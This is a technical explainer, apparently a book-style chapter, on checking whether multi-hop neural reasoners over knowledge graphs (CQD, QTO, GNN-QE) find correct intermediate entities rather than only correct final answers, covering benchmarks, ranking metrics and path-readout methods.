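# Checking the Intermediate Steps of Multi-Hop Neural Reasoning

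## Multi-hop queries and what a final-answer score leaves out

Multi-hop reasoning means answering a question through a chain of facts, where the result of one step is the starting point of the next. For example, to find the currency of a painter's home country, a system must first find the country and then its currency. Researchers study this in models that answer formal queries over a database of facts, and in language models that answer questions in ordinary text. In both cases, they usually compare only the final answer with a list of correct ones. This does not check which country the system found, and a wrong country quite often leads to the right currency.

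The difficulty is easiest to pin down in databases, where every step has a definite form.

### Knowledge graphs and missing facts

A knowledge graph is a set of facts, each written as a triple of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity. *Neural Graph Reasoning* (2023), a survey of query answering over such graphs, uses the example (Hinton, university, University of Toronto). The graph can be drawn with entities as points and triples as labelled arrows between them. Much of the research uses the datasets FB15k-237, a subset of the community-built knowledge base Freebase, and NELL995, which comes from a system called NELL.

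Real graphs are incomplete, so researchers often assume that a triple absent from the graph may still be true. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this the open-world assumption in *Exploring the Paradigm Shift from Grounding to Skolemization for Complex Query Answering*. Plain lookup fails when it needs a missing triple. For example, if no triple connects Yoshua Bengio to the University of Montreal, searching the graph won't identify the university as his employer.

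A neural link predictor is a model that scores how likely a triple is, even if nobody has recorded it. It represents each entity as a vector, a list of numbers learned from the known triples. For each relation, a scoring function takes the vectors of a head and a tail and returns a number, with a high number meaning that the link is plausible. In *Complex Query Answering with Neural Link Predictors*, Arakelyan, Daza and colleagues (2020) score links while answering a particular query. They rule out scoring every possible triple in advance and adding the likely ones to the graph, because it is intractable in both time and space. FB15k-237, for example, has 14,505 entities and 237 relations, which makes about 50 billion possible triples.

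### A two-hop query and its parts

Take a question from the survey: at what universities do the Turing Award winners work? In logic it becomes

?U : ∃V . win(Turing Award, V) ∧ university(V, U)

In words, the query is to find every U such that some V won the Turing Award and works at U. The Turing Award is the anchor entity, the one named in the question. U is the answer variable. V is the intermediate variable, which stands for an unnamed entity that connects the anchor to the answer. Grounding a variable means assigning a particular entity to it. With V grounded to Hinton and U to Toronto, the two triples form a complete reasoning path from the anchor to the answer.

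The literature labels queries by shape. A 2p query is a chain of two relations, like the one above, and a 3p query is a chain of three with two intermediate variables:

?T : ∃V₁, V₂ . r₁(a, V₁) ∧ r₂(V₁, V₂) ∧ r₃(V₂, T)

Here a is the anchor and T is the answer variable. The p in a label such as 1p stands for projection, which means moving from an entity along a relation to its neighbours. A 1p query has a single link, so it amounts to plain link prediction. Other labels cover branching shapes, such as 2i for two conditions on the same answer.

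Questions in ordinary language can have the same structure. *Complex Knowledge Base Question Answering* (Lan, He and colleagues, 2021) discusses a question about the first wife of the TV producer nominated for *The Jeff Probst Show*. The path runs from the show to its nominee, Jeff Probst, then to his spouses, and the word "first" selects the earliest marriage. The paper notes that datasets of such questions generally contain only questions and answers, with no annotation of the correct path. This partly explains why scoring the answer alone became the habit.

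*Neural Graph Reasoning* defines an answer as an assignment to every variable in the query, including V, so it is odd that the standard benchmarks score only U. The survey illustrates its definition with a version of the Turing Award question limited to winners in deep learning, and with a made-up ranking of assignments. The third-ranked assignment is (Welling, Toronto). The survey marks it as wrong because Max Welling is not one of the winners, although Toronto by itself is a correct university. The standard benchmarks would accept this assignment because they ignore V.

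### Easy and hard answers

Benchmark makers test a model on missing facts by hiding facts they have. *Fully Geometric Multi-Hop Reasoning on Knowledge Graphs with Transitive Relations* (2025) describes three nested graphs, with the training graph inside the validation graph and the validation graph inside the test graph. An answer is easy if some path leads to it through known triples alone, and hard if every path to it needs at least one hidden triple. The test counts only hard answers, those that appear in the test graph but not in the validation graph. In the deep-learning version of the Turing Award question, the visible graph leads only to Hinton's Toronto, so that answer is easy, while Bengio's Montreal and Yann LeCun's New York University are hard.

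A query–answer pair counts as "hard" if at least one link in its chain is hidden, whatever the chain's length. *Is Complex Query Answering Really Complex?* (Gregucci, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) counts how many links a model actually has to predict. For 98.1% of the 2p query–answer pairs in FB15k-237, the model has to predict only one link, because the other is already a training fact. The remaining 1.9% need both. Among 3p pairs, 97.2% need one predicted link and 0.1% need all three. NELL995 is similar, with 97.6% of its 2p pairs needing one prediction.

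Where several paths lead to the same answer, Gregucci and colleagues based these percentages on the path with the fewest missing links. A model may have reached the answer by a different path, and the percentages don't show whether it did.

### Scoring a ranked list

A model for these queries gives every entity in the graph a score and sorts them. Two measures then summarise where the correct answers landed. The reciprocal rank of an answer is 1 divided by its position, so first place earns 1, second place 1/2 and tenth place 1/10. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of these values. Hits at K is the share of correct answers that land in the first K places:

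MRR = (1/|A|) × Σ 1/rank(a)

Hits at K = (number of answers a in A with rank(a) ≤ K) / |A|

A is the set of answers under test and |A| is its size; papers then average over queries. In the usual "filtered" version of both measures, the evaluator removes all other correct answers from the list before finding an answer's rank. *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (2020) uses Tim Burton's films to explain why. *Alice in Wonderland* and *Edward Scissorhands* are both correct, so if a model ranks the first above the second, the second should not get a lower score because of it.

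Suppose that a model returns this list for the deep-learning version of the Turing Award question:

| Position | University | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Toronto | correct, easy |
| 2 | Montreal | correct, hard |
| 3 | Amsterdam | wrong |
| 4 | Oxford | wrong |
| 5 | New York University | correct, hard |

Only Montreal and New York University count toward the score. Removing the other correct answers moves Montreal up to first. Removing Toronto and Montreal puts New York University third, behind Amsterdam and Oxford. The filtered MRR is (1 + 1/3)/2, or about 0.67. Hits at 1 is 0.5 and Hits at 3 is 1. Without the filter, Montreal would rank second and New York University fifth, and the MRR would fall to 0.35.

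*A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction* (2022) points out that Hits at K gives an answer one place below the cut-off the same score as one a thousand places below. MRR does distinguish between ranks, though mostly near the top of the list. Both are answer-only metrics because V occurs in neither formula. Replacing every intermediate entity with a wrong one would leave both scores unchanged as long as the ranking of U stayed the same. Precision at K, the share of the first K entries that are correct, is better suited to intermediate variables.

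An average can also hide how a solver does on the few queries that need several predictions. Gregucci and colleagues broke down the scores of QTO, a solver that looks up known links and predicts the rest, by the number of missing links. On 3p queries in FB15k-237, its overall MRR was 15.6%, close to the 15.8% on query-answer pairs with one missing link, but its MRR on pairs with all three missing was 5.0%.

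They also modified CQD, the method of Arakelyan and colleagues, to give every training link the maximum score. This change, which only helps the method recall training facts, raised its 3p score from 7.8 to 11.0.

Their remedy was a set of rebalanced benchmarks. *CQD-SHAP* (2025), a later paper on explaining query answers, reports that the 2p portion of the new FB15k-237+H has 10,000 pairs that need one predicted link and 10,000 that need two. CQD's 2p score drops from 13.2 on the old benchmark to 4.4 on the new one. The new benchmarks improve what the test measures, but they still rank only final answers, so they don't address the missing V.

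### The country of Thomas Aquinas

A case from the CQD paper shows how much can go wrong behind a perfect score. CQD, short for Continuous Query Decomposition, scores each link in a query separately and, in one version, keeps a short list of likely entities for each variable. Arakelyan and colleagues asked it which international organisations contain the country of nationality of Thomas Aquinas:

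?O : ∃C . nationality(Thomas Aquinas, C) ∧ memberOf(C, O)

The benchmark lists four correct answers: the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the European Union, NATO and the World Trade Organisation. CQD ranked these four highest. After filtering, each of them ranks first, so MRR and Hits at 1 are both 1, the highest possible score.

The graph's value for C is Italy. (Aquinas died in 1274, some six centuries before there was an Italian state, so "correct" here means "in agreement with the graph".) CQD did not use Italy. Arakelyan, Daza and colleagues (2021) listed the pairs behind the ranking in the slides for their conference talk, and the countries in them are the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. Some of these pairs are wrong only at the first hop. For example, Aquinas was not German, but Germany does belong to the OECD. Another pairs the United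 States with the European Union, so both hops are false even though the European Union is a correct answer.

Italy and Germany belong to all four organisations, so substituting one for the other doesn't change the final list. Whenever many intermediate entities share the same neighbours, the second hop can return the right answer even if the first hop picked the wrong entity. The paper calls the wrong country "incorrect (although related)". A link predictor's mistakes tend to be plausible in this way, which makes them more likely to lead to the right answer.

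In the same paper, CQD also reached correct answers through correct intermediate steps. For a query about the genres of films in which Martin Lawrence appeared, it ranked the seven correct genres in the first seven places, and the intermediate films it found were ones he had appeared in. Any metric that scores only final answers would rate both results as perfect. Arakelyan and colleagues could tell them apart only because CQD's candidates for the intermediate variable can be inspected, unlike in models that compress the whole query into a single vector. The two queries show that a perfect score is compatible with the Aquinas pattern, but they were hand-picked and can't establish how common it is.

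### Four separate questions

"Did the model reason correctly?" runs together several questions that need different tests.

Is the answer right? An answer-only metric settles this, and nothing else.

Each step can be checked for truth, because a hop with its variables filled in is either a fact or not. CQD's route through Germany fails this check at the first hop.

The steps form a single path only if each one begins at the entity where the previous one ended and the last one ends on the answer. Steps can all be true and still not connect, for example when they state facts about two different countries.

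Reliance means that the answer depends on the intermediate steps, so that altering a step, or removing the evidence for it, would change the answer. A model can produce a flawless chain of steps without using it to reach the answer.

An example query shows how these can differ. It asks for the currency of the home country of Inés Valdor, a fictional painter from Spain. In all four cases below, the system first answers "the euro". The fifth column gives its answer after an experimenter replaces every country in the steps with Sweden, whose currency is the krona.

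| Steps behind the answer | Answer right? | Each step true? | Steps join? | Answer after the swap | Answer depends on steps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valdor comes from Portugal; Portugal uses the euro | yes | no | yes | krona | yes |
| Valdor comes from Spain; Portugal uses the euro | yes | yes | no | euro | no |
| Valdor comes from Spain; Spain uses the euro | yes | yes | yes | euro | no |
| Valdor comes from Spain; Spain uses the euro | yes | yes | yes | krona | yes |

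The Portuguese case has the same structure as the Aquinas case. The answer depends on the steps, but one of them is false, so showing that an answer relies on its steps does not show that the steps are true. In the case that mixes Spain and Portugal, a checker that examined each statement separately would find no errors.

If every step is true, and the steps join into a path that matches the query from anchor to answer, then the answer is right. A wrong answer therefore guarantees a fault somewhere along the way, but it doesn't show where. For example, the system may have found Spain correctly and then looked up the wrong currency. However, a system can also reach the right answer without a sound path, and people assume otherwise when they read a high MRR as evidence of multi-hop reasoning.

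The bottom two rows have identical steps and answers, but in the upper one the system might simply answer "the euro" for any painter with a Spanish-sounding name. To tell the two apart, the experimenter has to change something and see whether the answer changes, because reading the steps would not reveal the difference.

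## Deciding what counts as a correct intermediate step

Evaluators must choose what to compare an intermediate step with before they can mark it true or false. For a knowledge graph, they have three options: the training graph, the fuller graph that the benchmark's makers held back for testing, and the judgement of people who look the fact up. The choice can change a model's score a great deal.

### The source of truth

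The training graph is the easiest to use but the least suitable, because the task is to predict links it lacks. A checker that treats the graph as complete will reject every step the model had to infer. In the Turing Award question, it would reject Bengio's post at Montreal, one of the links the model is supposed to predict.

The test graph contains the hidden triples, so checking against it gives the right result for Bengio. But it can't contain facts that nobody entered, and there are many of these. In Freebase, the source of FB15k-237, the place of birth was missing for 71% of people, according to *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015). Scoring against the test graph means treating every absent triple as false, which researchers call the closed-world assumption.

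Yang, Lin and Zhang (2022), in *Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption*, show what this can do to a score. They trained a query-answering model called BetaE on FB15k-237 and looked at one test question: which sports were included in the 1956 Summer Olympics? The benchmark had two test answers, swimming and sailing. BetaE ranked both of them fifth after filtering, for an MRR of 20%. The four sports above them were water polo, boxing, dressage and show jumping, and all four really were part of the 1956 Games. Going through the first 30 predictions by hand, Yang and colleagues also found canoe sprint and cycling. Once all six join the answer list, filtering puts canoe sprint third, cycling fourth and the other six answers first:

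MRR = (6 × 1 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 8 ≈ 0.82

The model is the same in both cases. The corrected figure is probably too favorable to BetaE, though, because only answers it had already ranked in its top 30 could be added to the list, which left out any correct sport it had missed.

Yang and colleagues also work out how the error behaves in general. Suppose that a query has N true answers outside the training graph, that a share β of them is missing from the test graph too, and that the model recognises a share ℓ of the true answers. If facts go missing at random, the expected score is roughly

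MRR ≈ (ln(ℓβ(N + 2)) + 0.577) / (β(N + 1))

When 10 of 20 true answers are unrecorded, a perfect model scores about 0.28, and a model that recognises only half of the true answers scores about 0.22. The perfect model scores poorly because it often ranks unrecorded true answers above recorded ones. For the same reason, a big improvement in a model barely changes its score.

Missing triples are a bigger problem for chains than for single facts, because one missing link can make a whole true path look false. If a graph contained 80% of the true triples and the gaps fell at random, it would contain every link of only 64% of the true two-hop paths and 51% of the three-hop ones.

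Human judgement can fill some of the gaps, but the work is laborious. *Re-thinking Knowledge Graph Completion Evaluation from an Information Retrieval Perspective* (2022) took a sample of FB15k-237's 20,466 test triples and pooled the top ten predictions of several models for each sampled triple. Two annotators independently searched the web for each predicted triple and had to supply a link to an approved source, such as Wikipedia or IMDB. A true triple would still be missed if none of the models ranked it in its top ten.

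People also disagree about whether a triple is true. *CoDEx* (2020), a benchmark for predicting missing triples, includes false triples that its makers found by hand-labelling plausible predictions absent from the graph. Their labels matched those of other annotators 89.5% of the time. In 81% of the disagreements, the makers had marked the triple as true and the other annotator had marked it as false.

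A match with the test graph is therefore good evidence that a step is true, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is false. A step score computed from the graph is best treated as a lower bound. People can check a sample of the rejected steps to roughly estimate how much higher the true score is.

### Several right entities at once

Many intermediate variables have more than one correct value. *Similarity-Constrained Reweighting for Complex Query Answering on Knowledge Graphs* (2026) uses the question of which drugs treat diseases that have headache as a symptom:

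?D : ∃V . symptomOf(headache, V) ∧ treatedBy(V, D)

Migraine is a correct value for V, and so is any other disease that has headache as a symptom and a drug to treat it. The paper defines an answer set for every variable in a query, including the intermediate ones. For V it is

A(V) = all entities e for which some drug d makes both symptomOf(headache, e) and treatedBy(e, d) true

The query requires only that some V exists, so a model needs to find just one valid disease, such as migraine. A checker that accepts only one recorded value would wrongly fail a model that found a different valid one. Text benchmarks can have the same problem when they record only one gold chain, the sequence of steps their makers intended.

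Fewer members of A(V) count as correct once the model has chosen a final answer. If the answer is ibuprofen, V has to be a headache disease that ibuprofen treats. A headache disease that doctors treat only with other drugs is still in A(V), but it is not a correct intermediate step for that answer.

A large set of correct values for an intermediate variable can make a query harder to answer. Gregucci and colleagues counted, for each query–answer pair, how many entities in the graph fit the intermediate variable, and found that CQD's MRR fell as this number rose. Their explanation is that only some of the fitting entities help to predict the next link, and the model has to pick those out. But a large set makes a check on the variable alone easier to pass, because a careless guess is more likely to be acceptable. The size of the set is therefore worth reporting next to the score.

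### True paths that are not reasons

In all the queries so far, the question fixes the relations, so a path of true triples that matches the query proves the answer. Many graph reasoners instead receive a one-hop question whose answer is missing and look for a path of other triples that leads to the answer and can serve as its explanation. The model chooses the relations in this path, so every triple in it can be true without giving any reason to believe the answer.

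*Is Multi-Hop Reasoning Really Explainable?* (Lv, Cao and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the actor Chuck Connors and the question (Chuck Connors, manner of death, ?). A model correctly answered "natural causes", but its path ran through Los Angeles as a place of birth and death, which has no bearing on how someone died. The path reaches the right answer because many people in the graph were born and died in Los Angeles, and natural causes is the most common manner of death.

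Lv and colleagues built a benchmark called BIMR to measure how often this happens. It uses a graph of 15,817 entities and 176,524 triples from Wikidata, with 5% of the triples set aside for testing. For every test triple, they collected every path of up to three training triples that connects its head to its tail. This gave about 16 million paths, too many for people to judge.

They got around this by replacing the entities in each path with variables, which turns the path into a rule. Here is one of them:

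cast member(X, Y) ← producer(X, A) ∧ spouse(A, Y)

Under one rule, Y acted in film X because Y is married to the film's producer. One path behind this rule leads from *Veer-Zaara* to its producer, Aditya Chopra, and then to his wife, Rani Mukherjee, who did appear in the film. Everything in the path is true, but the annotators scored it 0. They gave full marks to a path concluding that Tom Waits plays the piano because he is a pianist and pianists use pianos.

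The 16 million paths are instances of 96,019 rules. People labelled 15,458 of these rules, or 16%, which cover about 91% of the paths. Lv and colleagues chose the rules that AnyBURL, a program that mines rules from a graph and scores its confidence in each, had given a confidence of at least 0.01. Annotators looked at up to ten real paths for each rule, 102,694 in total, and marked each path as reasonable (1), partially reasonable (0.5) or unreasonable (0). A rule's score is the average of these marks. For the remaining rules, Lv and colleagues used labelled samples of 500 to set a flat score of 0.005 for rules that AnyBURL had found but given a lower confidence, and 0.069 for rules it had not found.

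BIMR uses these scores in three metrics. Let T be the set of test triples. For each triple t in T, let found(t) be 1 if the model finds any path from the head of t to its tail and 0 otherwise, and let S(t) be the score of the model's highest-ranked path for t.

Path recall = Σ found(t) / |T|

Local interpretability = Σ found(t) × S(t) / Σ found(t)

Global interpretability = path recall × local interpretability

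Path recall is the fraction of test triples for which the model finds a path. Local interpretability is the average score of those paths as explanations. Global interpretability is the product of the two. The number of found paths cancels, so the product is the average score over all test triples, with a zero for each triple where the model found no path.

Some of the results are below, in percent. The upper bound comes from always picking the best-scoring path that exists for each triple.

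| Model | Hits at 1 | Path recall | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHop-DistMult | 41.8 | 89.4 | 30.6 | 27.4 |
| RuleGuider-DistMult | 38.8 | 89.3 | 34.3 | 30.6 |
| AnyBURL | 45.9 | 98.9 | 38.4 | 38.0 |
| NeuralLP | 19.0 | 10.2 | 80.4 | 8.2 |
| Upper bound | – | 99.9 | 63.4 | 63.4 |

MultiHop trains an agent to walk through the graph from the head entity, and RuleGuider is a version that also rewards the agent for following high-confidence rules. RuleGuider gets fewer answers right than MultiHop but finds better paths, so ranking the two by their answers would put the model with worse paths first. AnyBURL, which only applies its mined rules, beats both on answers and paths.

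NeuralLP's results show why coverage has to be reported alongside quality. Its local score of 80.4% is by far the best in the study and more than twice AnyBURL's, so reporting that score alone would make NeuralLP look like the most trustworthy model. But it finds a path for only 10.2% of the test triples, so its global score is 8.2% (0.102 × 0.804 = 0.082). Coverage is low because NeuralLP's explanations use only high-confidence rules, and for most triples none of those rules matches a real path.

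The upper bound of 63.4 is quite low, considering that it assumes a perfect choice of path every time. For many true facts, the graph contains no short path that people accept as a good reason. Manner of death is a likely example, and Lv and colleagues say much the same of cause of death. A model's score should therefore be compared with 63.4 rather than 100. RuleGuider-DistMult, the best of the path-walking models, is still 51.7% below the bound, and AnyBURL reaches only about 60% of it.

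All of this depends on whether a rule's score is a reasonable estimate of a particular path's score. Lv and colleagues tested this by having three annotators directly judge 300 sampled paths to correct answers from each model. The global scores based on rules differed from those based on direct labels by 1.8 points on average, which is close enough to support the overall pattern but not to separate models that are a few points apart. MultiHop-DistMult trails RuleGuider-DistMult by 3.2 points on the rule scores but by only 1.0 on direct labels. The rule miner AMIE+ had the largest error, scoring 32.4 by the rules and 26.5 by direct labels, which moves it from second place to below both of those models.

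AnyBURL comes first on direct labels too, with 35.9, which suggests that its lead isn't just a result of its having helped to select the rules that people labelled.

Lv and colleagues also tried using the confidence of mined rules as the score instead of human labels. This worked much less well, with results off by 11.8 to 18.5 points on average, depending on the mining program. The errors were largest for the path-walking models. As the Los Angeles path shows, a rule can hold often in the data without explaining its conclusion.

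### Whether the query needs more than one prediction

A step can also be true and relevant but still be weak evidence of reasoning, because the model may have memorised it. Gregucci and colleagues found that most query-answer pairs in the standard 2p and 3p benchmarks have only one missing link. If that link is the last one, the earlier links are in the training graph, and a model that gets the intermediate entity right may only have recalled a known fact.

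Gregucci and colleagues call a query–answer pair full-inference if every link in its path is missing from the training graph, and partial-inference if some links are missing and others are known. Difficulty can therefore vary between answers to the same query. One of their three-link queries asks which actors performed in a film that was shot in New York City and distributed on Blu-ray. A model has to predict only one link to reach Kirsten Dunst, because the training graph already contains the other two, but it has to predict all three to reach Andy Serkis.

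Full-inference pairs are scarce because of how the benchmarks hide facts. The test set of FB15k-237 is a random 6.6% of the graph's triples (20,438 of 310,079). If each link in a two-hop path had an independent 6.6% chance of being hidden, only about 3% of the paths with at least one hidden link would have both links hidden. The actual share is lower, at 1.9%, partly because Gregucci and colleagues use the easiest path to each answer.

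The harder benchmarks, FB15k-237+H and NELL995+H, keep the same graphs and hidden triples but choose the queries differently. Each query shape has 10,000 query-answer pairs for every simpler shape it can reduce to, plus 10,000 full-inference pairs. The 3p set, for example, has 30,000 pairs, 10,000 each with one, two and three missing links. No anchor entity or relation appears in more than 20% of the pairs of any shape. In the old benchmark, the United States was an anchor in 30.1% of the queries that place three conditions on the answer (3i). The new benchmarks also add two query shapes, a chain of four links and an intersection of four conditions.

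A third benchmark, ICEWS18+H, instead hides facts by date. It uses a database of dated political events, training models on the earliest 80% of the links and testing them on later ones. Even single links are much harder to predict in this setting. QTO has an MRR of 16.6% on them, compared with 46.7% on FB15k-237.

Scores on the harder benchmarks are far lower. QTO's MRR on 3i queries falls from 54.6% on FB15k-237 to 10.1% on FB15k-237+H. Lu and colleagues report that its average over 14 query shapes falls from 27.1% to 9.7%. Their own method, LVSA, scores below QTO on the old benchmark, at 22.4%, but above it on the new one, at 12.2%.

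QTO itself did not get worse, since Gregucci and colleagues used the same trained link predictor both times. Their breakdown of its 2p scores shows where the fall comes from:

| QTO's MRR on 2p queries (%) | FB15k-237 | FB15k-237+H |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 16.6 | 4.9 |
| Pairs with one missing link | 16.7 | 14.4 |
| Pairs with two missing links | 4.0 | 3.8 |

The score barely changes within each group. QTO was always poor at predicting two links in a row, but the old benchmark had too few such pairs for this to affect the average.

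The new average is still oddly low. With 10,000 pairs in each group, one would expect about 9.1, halfway between 14.4 and 3.8. The average is probably lower because MRR is averaged within each query first and then across queries. After filling the quota of one-link pairs, Gregucci and colleagues kept adding queries but used only their two-link answers, so most queries probably contribute only two-link answers. Lu and colleagues describe the new benchmarks as testing "exclusively" queries with no known links. The benchmarks also include one-link pairs, but two-link pairs do dominate the 2p average. Anyone who uses these benchmarks should report each group separately, both for answers and for any score on the intermediate steps.

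The older query sets are still in use. *Similarity-Constrained Reweighting*, from November 2026, evaluates its method on the collection that Hongyu Ren and Jure Leskovec published in 2020.

Even on harder queries, a right answer may not have come from the right steps. *Counting Still Counts* (Brunink, Daza and colleagues, 2025) compares neural models with RELAX, a method that requires no training. Its example asks for the location of the baseball team that Aaron Judge plays for, when the graph has no link from Judge to the Yankees or from the Yankees to the USA. RELAX replaces Judge with a variable and counts the paths from any player through any team to each location. It ranks locations with more paths higher and breaks ties with even looser counts. The USA ranks first, as it would for any other player, because the ranking does not depend on the name in the question.

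On the 3p queries (three-link chains) of FB15k-237+H, RELAX has an MRR of 3.9%, against 4.0% for the best neural model and 3.7% for QTO. On the 3p queries of NELL995+H, the best neural model is clearly ahead, with QTO at 8.0% and RELAX at 5.2%. RELAX falls further behind on the other query shapes in FB15k-237+H, especially those with several conditions on the answer. On 3i queries, for example, it gets 5.2% and CQD gets 12.8%. Brunink and colleagues found that the top answers of RELAX and the neural models overlap very little, so the neural models are probably not just counting paths. But on the 3p queries of FB15k-237+H, the best of them scores about the same as a method that never identifies the intermediate entities, and we can't tell from its answers alone whether it identified them.

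## Reading intermediate entities out of knowledge-graph reasoners

To check an intermediate entity, an evaluator first has to identify it with a readout, a procedure that turns the model's internal state into a named entity. Some models score named candidates for every variable, so the readout mostly prints scores the model has already computed. Others carry a vector or a region of space from hop to hop without linking it to a named entity. For these models, the evaluator has to add a naming step, which can introduce errors even when the model made none.

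### Short lists and fuzzy sets

CQD-Beam is the version of CQD that produced the Aquinas result. To find drugs that interact with proteins associated with a certain disease, it scores every entity in the graph as a possible protein and keeps the best k. For each protein, it then keeps the best k drugs, which leaves at most k² pairs. It ranks the pairs by combining each pair's two link scores, for example by multiplying them. Arakelyan and colleagues tried values of k from 4 to 256. Each remaining drug is already paired with the protein that led to it, so reading out the protein takes no extra work.

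The evaluator sees only the entities that the search keeps, though. If 300 proteins fit the query and k is 256, the search discards at least 44 of them, along with any drug reachable only through them. CQD-Beam gives no path for a discarded drug, so an accuracy figure for its intermediate entities leaves out the correct answers that the search missed, which are probably the harder ones.

*Neural-Symbolic Models for Logical Queries on Knowledge Graphs* (Zhu, Galkin and colleagues, 2022) introduced GNN-QE, which instead keeps every candidate. It represents each variable as a fuzzy set, which gives every entity in the graph a degree of membership between 0 and 1, or 14,505 numbers per variable on FB15k-237. To follow a relation, GNN-QE places a copy of the relation's vector on every entity, scaled by that entity's membership, and passes messages along the graph's edges for four rounds. A small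 network then converts the result at each entity into its membership in the next set. Where two conditions apply to the same variable, GNN-QE multiplies the memberships, so someone with 0.9 for having won the Turing Award and 0.5 for working in deep learning gets 0.45.

Zhu and colleagues read out each set by listing the entities with the highest membership, ignoring any below 0.1. One of their examples is a three-hop query that goes from Greece to the Olympic Games it took part in, then to the sports at those Games, and finally to teams that play those sports. Apart from recorded facts, the strongest predictions for the Games were the 2010 Winter Olympics and the Summer Olympics of 1920, 1928, 1988, 1992 and 2012. They mark only the 2010 Games as correct. Greece has competed at every modern Summer Olympics, so the other five predictions are also correct but missing from the graph.

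Zhu and colleagues also picked a random correct path and looked up how GNN-QE ranked its entities. The 2010 Winter Olympics and ice hockey each ranked first in their sets, but the Florida Panthers, an ice hockey team, ranked 433rd among the answers, so the error came on the last hop.

Each fuzzy set covers one variable, so it doesn't record which entities go together. In this example, the 2010 Winter Olympics are near the top of one set and soccer is near the top of the next, but the Winter Olympics don't include soccer. An evaluator who takes the top entity from each set may get a path that GNN-QE gave little weight to, or entities that don't form a path.

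Training compares only the final set with the correct answers, but the intermediate sets are still readable, probably because GNN-QE uses the same network for every hop. The network learns to output entity memberships on the last hop, where it gets feedback, and does the same on the earlier ones. Zhu and colleagues also block the training signal from reaching the early hops of a chain, because it was very noisy there. This probably helps too, because it stops training from changing the early sets in ways that improve the final answer but leave the sets no longer listing entities.

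### QTO's forward and backward passes

*Answering Complex Logical Queries on Knowledge Graphs via Query Computation Tree Optimization* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2023) presents QTO, a method that finds the best path to every possible answer. QTO first uses a link predictor to fill in a table for each relation, with a row for every possible head and a column for every possible tail. Recorded triples get a score of exactly 1, and the others get scores based on the link predictor, capped at 0.9999.

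The predictor's raw probabilities for one head and relation add up to 1 across all tails, so if a disease has 50 correct drugs, their probabilities can average at most 0.02. Before using these scores, Bai and colleagues therefore multiply each one by the number of tails already recorded for that head and relation, or by 1 if there are none.

The search itself is easiest to follow with made-up scores. Take the question about the currency of Inés Valdor's home country, and suppose that the link predictor considers only two countries and two currencies:

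| Country | Home country of Valdor | Uses the euro | Product for the euro | Uses the krona | Product for the krona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Portugal | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

The forward pass works from the anchor to the answer and computes the best score that each entity can reach. With C for the country and A for the currency, it computes

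T(C = c) = homeCountry(Valdor, c)

T(A = a) = the maximum over all c of T(C = c) × currency(c, a)

1. The first hop gives Spain 0.9 and Portugal 0.6.
2. For the euro, the two routes have products of 0.27 and 0.48. QTO keeps the larger, so the euro scores 0.48.
3. For the krona, the products are 0.09 and 0.06, so the krona scores 0.09.
4. QTO ranks the euro first.

The backward pass starts from an answer a and recovers the entity behind its score:

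C = the c with the largest T(C = c) × currency(c, a)

Given the answer "euro", the backward pass returns Portugal, because Portugal supports that answer best under these scores. But Valdor is from Spain, and the link predictor rates Spain the more likely home country, at 0.9 against 0.6 for Portugal. An evaluator who wants to know whether the model can find Valdor's home country should look at the first-hop scores.

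QTO's backward pass returns a path for any answer, including a wrong one. For the krona, it returns Spain, which is the right country, followed by the false claim that Spain uses the krona. The path for a wrong answer looks just like the path for a right one, so a path from QTO is no evidence that the answer is correct.

On longer chains, the backward pass fills in one variable at a time, starting next to the answer. In a three-hop query, it picks V₂ based on the answer and then V₁ based on V₂. The entities it returns always belong to a single path, unlike the top entries of separate fuzzy sets. Bai and colleagues prove that no other path gives that answer a higher score. The answer's score comes from this path, because the forward pass keeps only the maximum. If the score is exactly 1, the graph already contained every link on the path, since a predicted link can't score above 0.9999.

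### How often QTO's entities are right

To measure the quality of these paths, Bai and colleagues ran the backward pass for the hard answers in the test set. They counted a path as valid if every triple in it appears in the full graph, so on a three-hop query both intermediate entities have to be right. These are the results for chains on FB15k-237:

| Correct answers included | 2p (%) | 3p (%) |
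|---|---|---|
| Those QTO ranked first | 88.6 | 85.1 |
| Those in its top 3 | 83.7 | 79.0 |
| Those in its top 10 | 77.8 | 72.3 |
| All of them | 65.7 | 56.7 |

Bai and colleagues attribute the gap to the link predictor's confidence. Answers near the top have high scores, which require a path whose links all score well. If a correct answer ranks low, the link predictor has given a low score to some link on every true path to it. The backward pass returns the highest-scoring path, so it returns a false path if one scores even slightly higher.

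One of their examples is a query for films featuring a woman who won an award for the film *8 Women*. Catherine Deneuve and Isabelle Huppert both did. For *Dancer in the Dark*, which QTO ranked first, the backward pass correctly returned Deneuve. For *Heaven's Gate*, which QTO ranked 919th, the backward pass returned Deneuve again. She is a correct value for the variable in other answers, but the actress in this film is Huppert.

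However, an answer's rank is only a rough guide to whether its intermediate entity is correct. In a query about sports teams that share a colour with Georgia Tech, QTO ranked the Chicago White Sox 10th but reached them through black, which is not one of the university's colours in the graph. It ranked the Kansas City Royals 31st and Barnsley F.C. 48th, both through white, which is correct.

The 88.6% figure also covers only a small part of the test. QTO ranked 14.3% of the hard 2p answers first, and 14.7% of the 3p ones. If all answers count equally, the results imply that about 62% of the paths were valid for the 2p answers it did not rank first, and about 52% for the 3p ones. The lower figures better measure how well QTO finds intermediate entities in general, while the higher ones apply when an evaluator already knows that the top answer is correct.

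The paper's abstract gives the accuracy as "over 90%". This is a fair summary of the first-ranked results, which average 91.7% over three datasets and eight query shapes. But FB15k, an older dataset where QTO scores 98.2% on 2p queries, raises that average a lot. Lu and colleagues point out that FB15k leaks answers because it contains relations that are inverses of each other. On NELL995 3p queries, QTO's accuracy is 81.8% for answers ranked first and 64.4% over all correct answers.

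Most of these queries also need only one predicted link, as Gregucci and colleagues found for the same datasets. QTO gives the recorded links a score of 1, which often narrows the candidates for the intermediate entity considerably. Bai and colleagues don't report accuracy by the number of missing links, so we can't tell from their figures how well QTO identifies the entity when it has to predict every link.

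### When the model keeps only a vector

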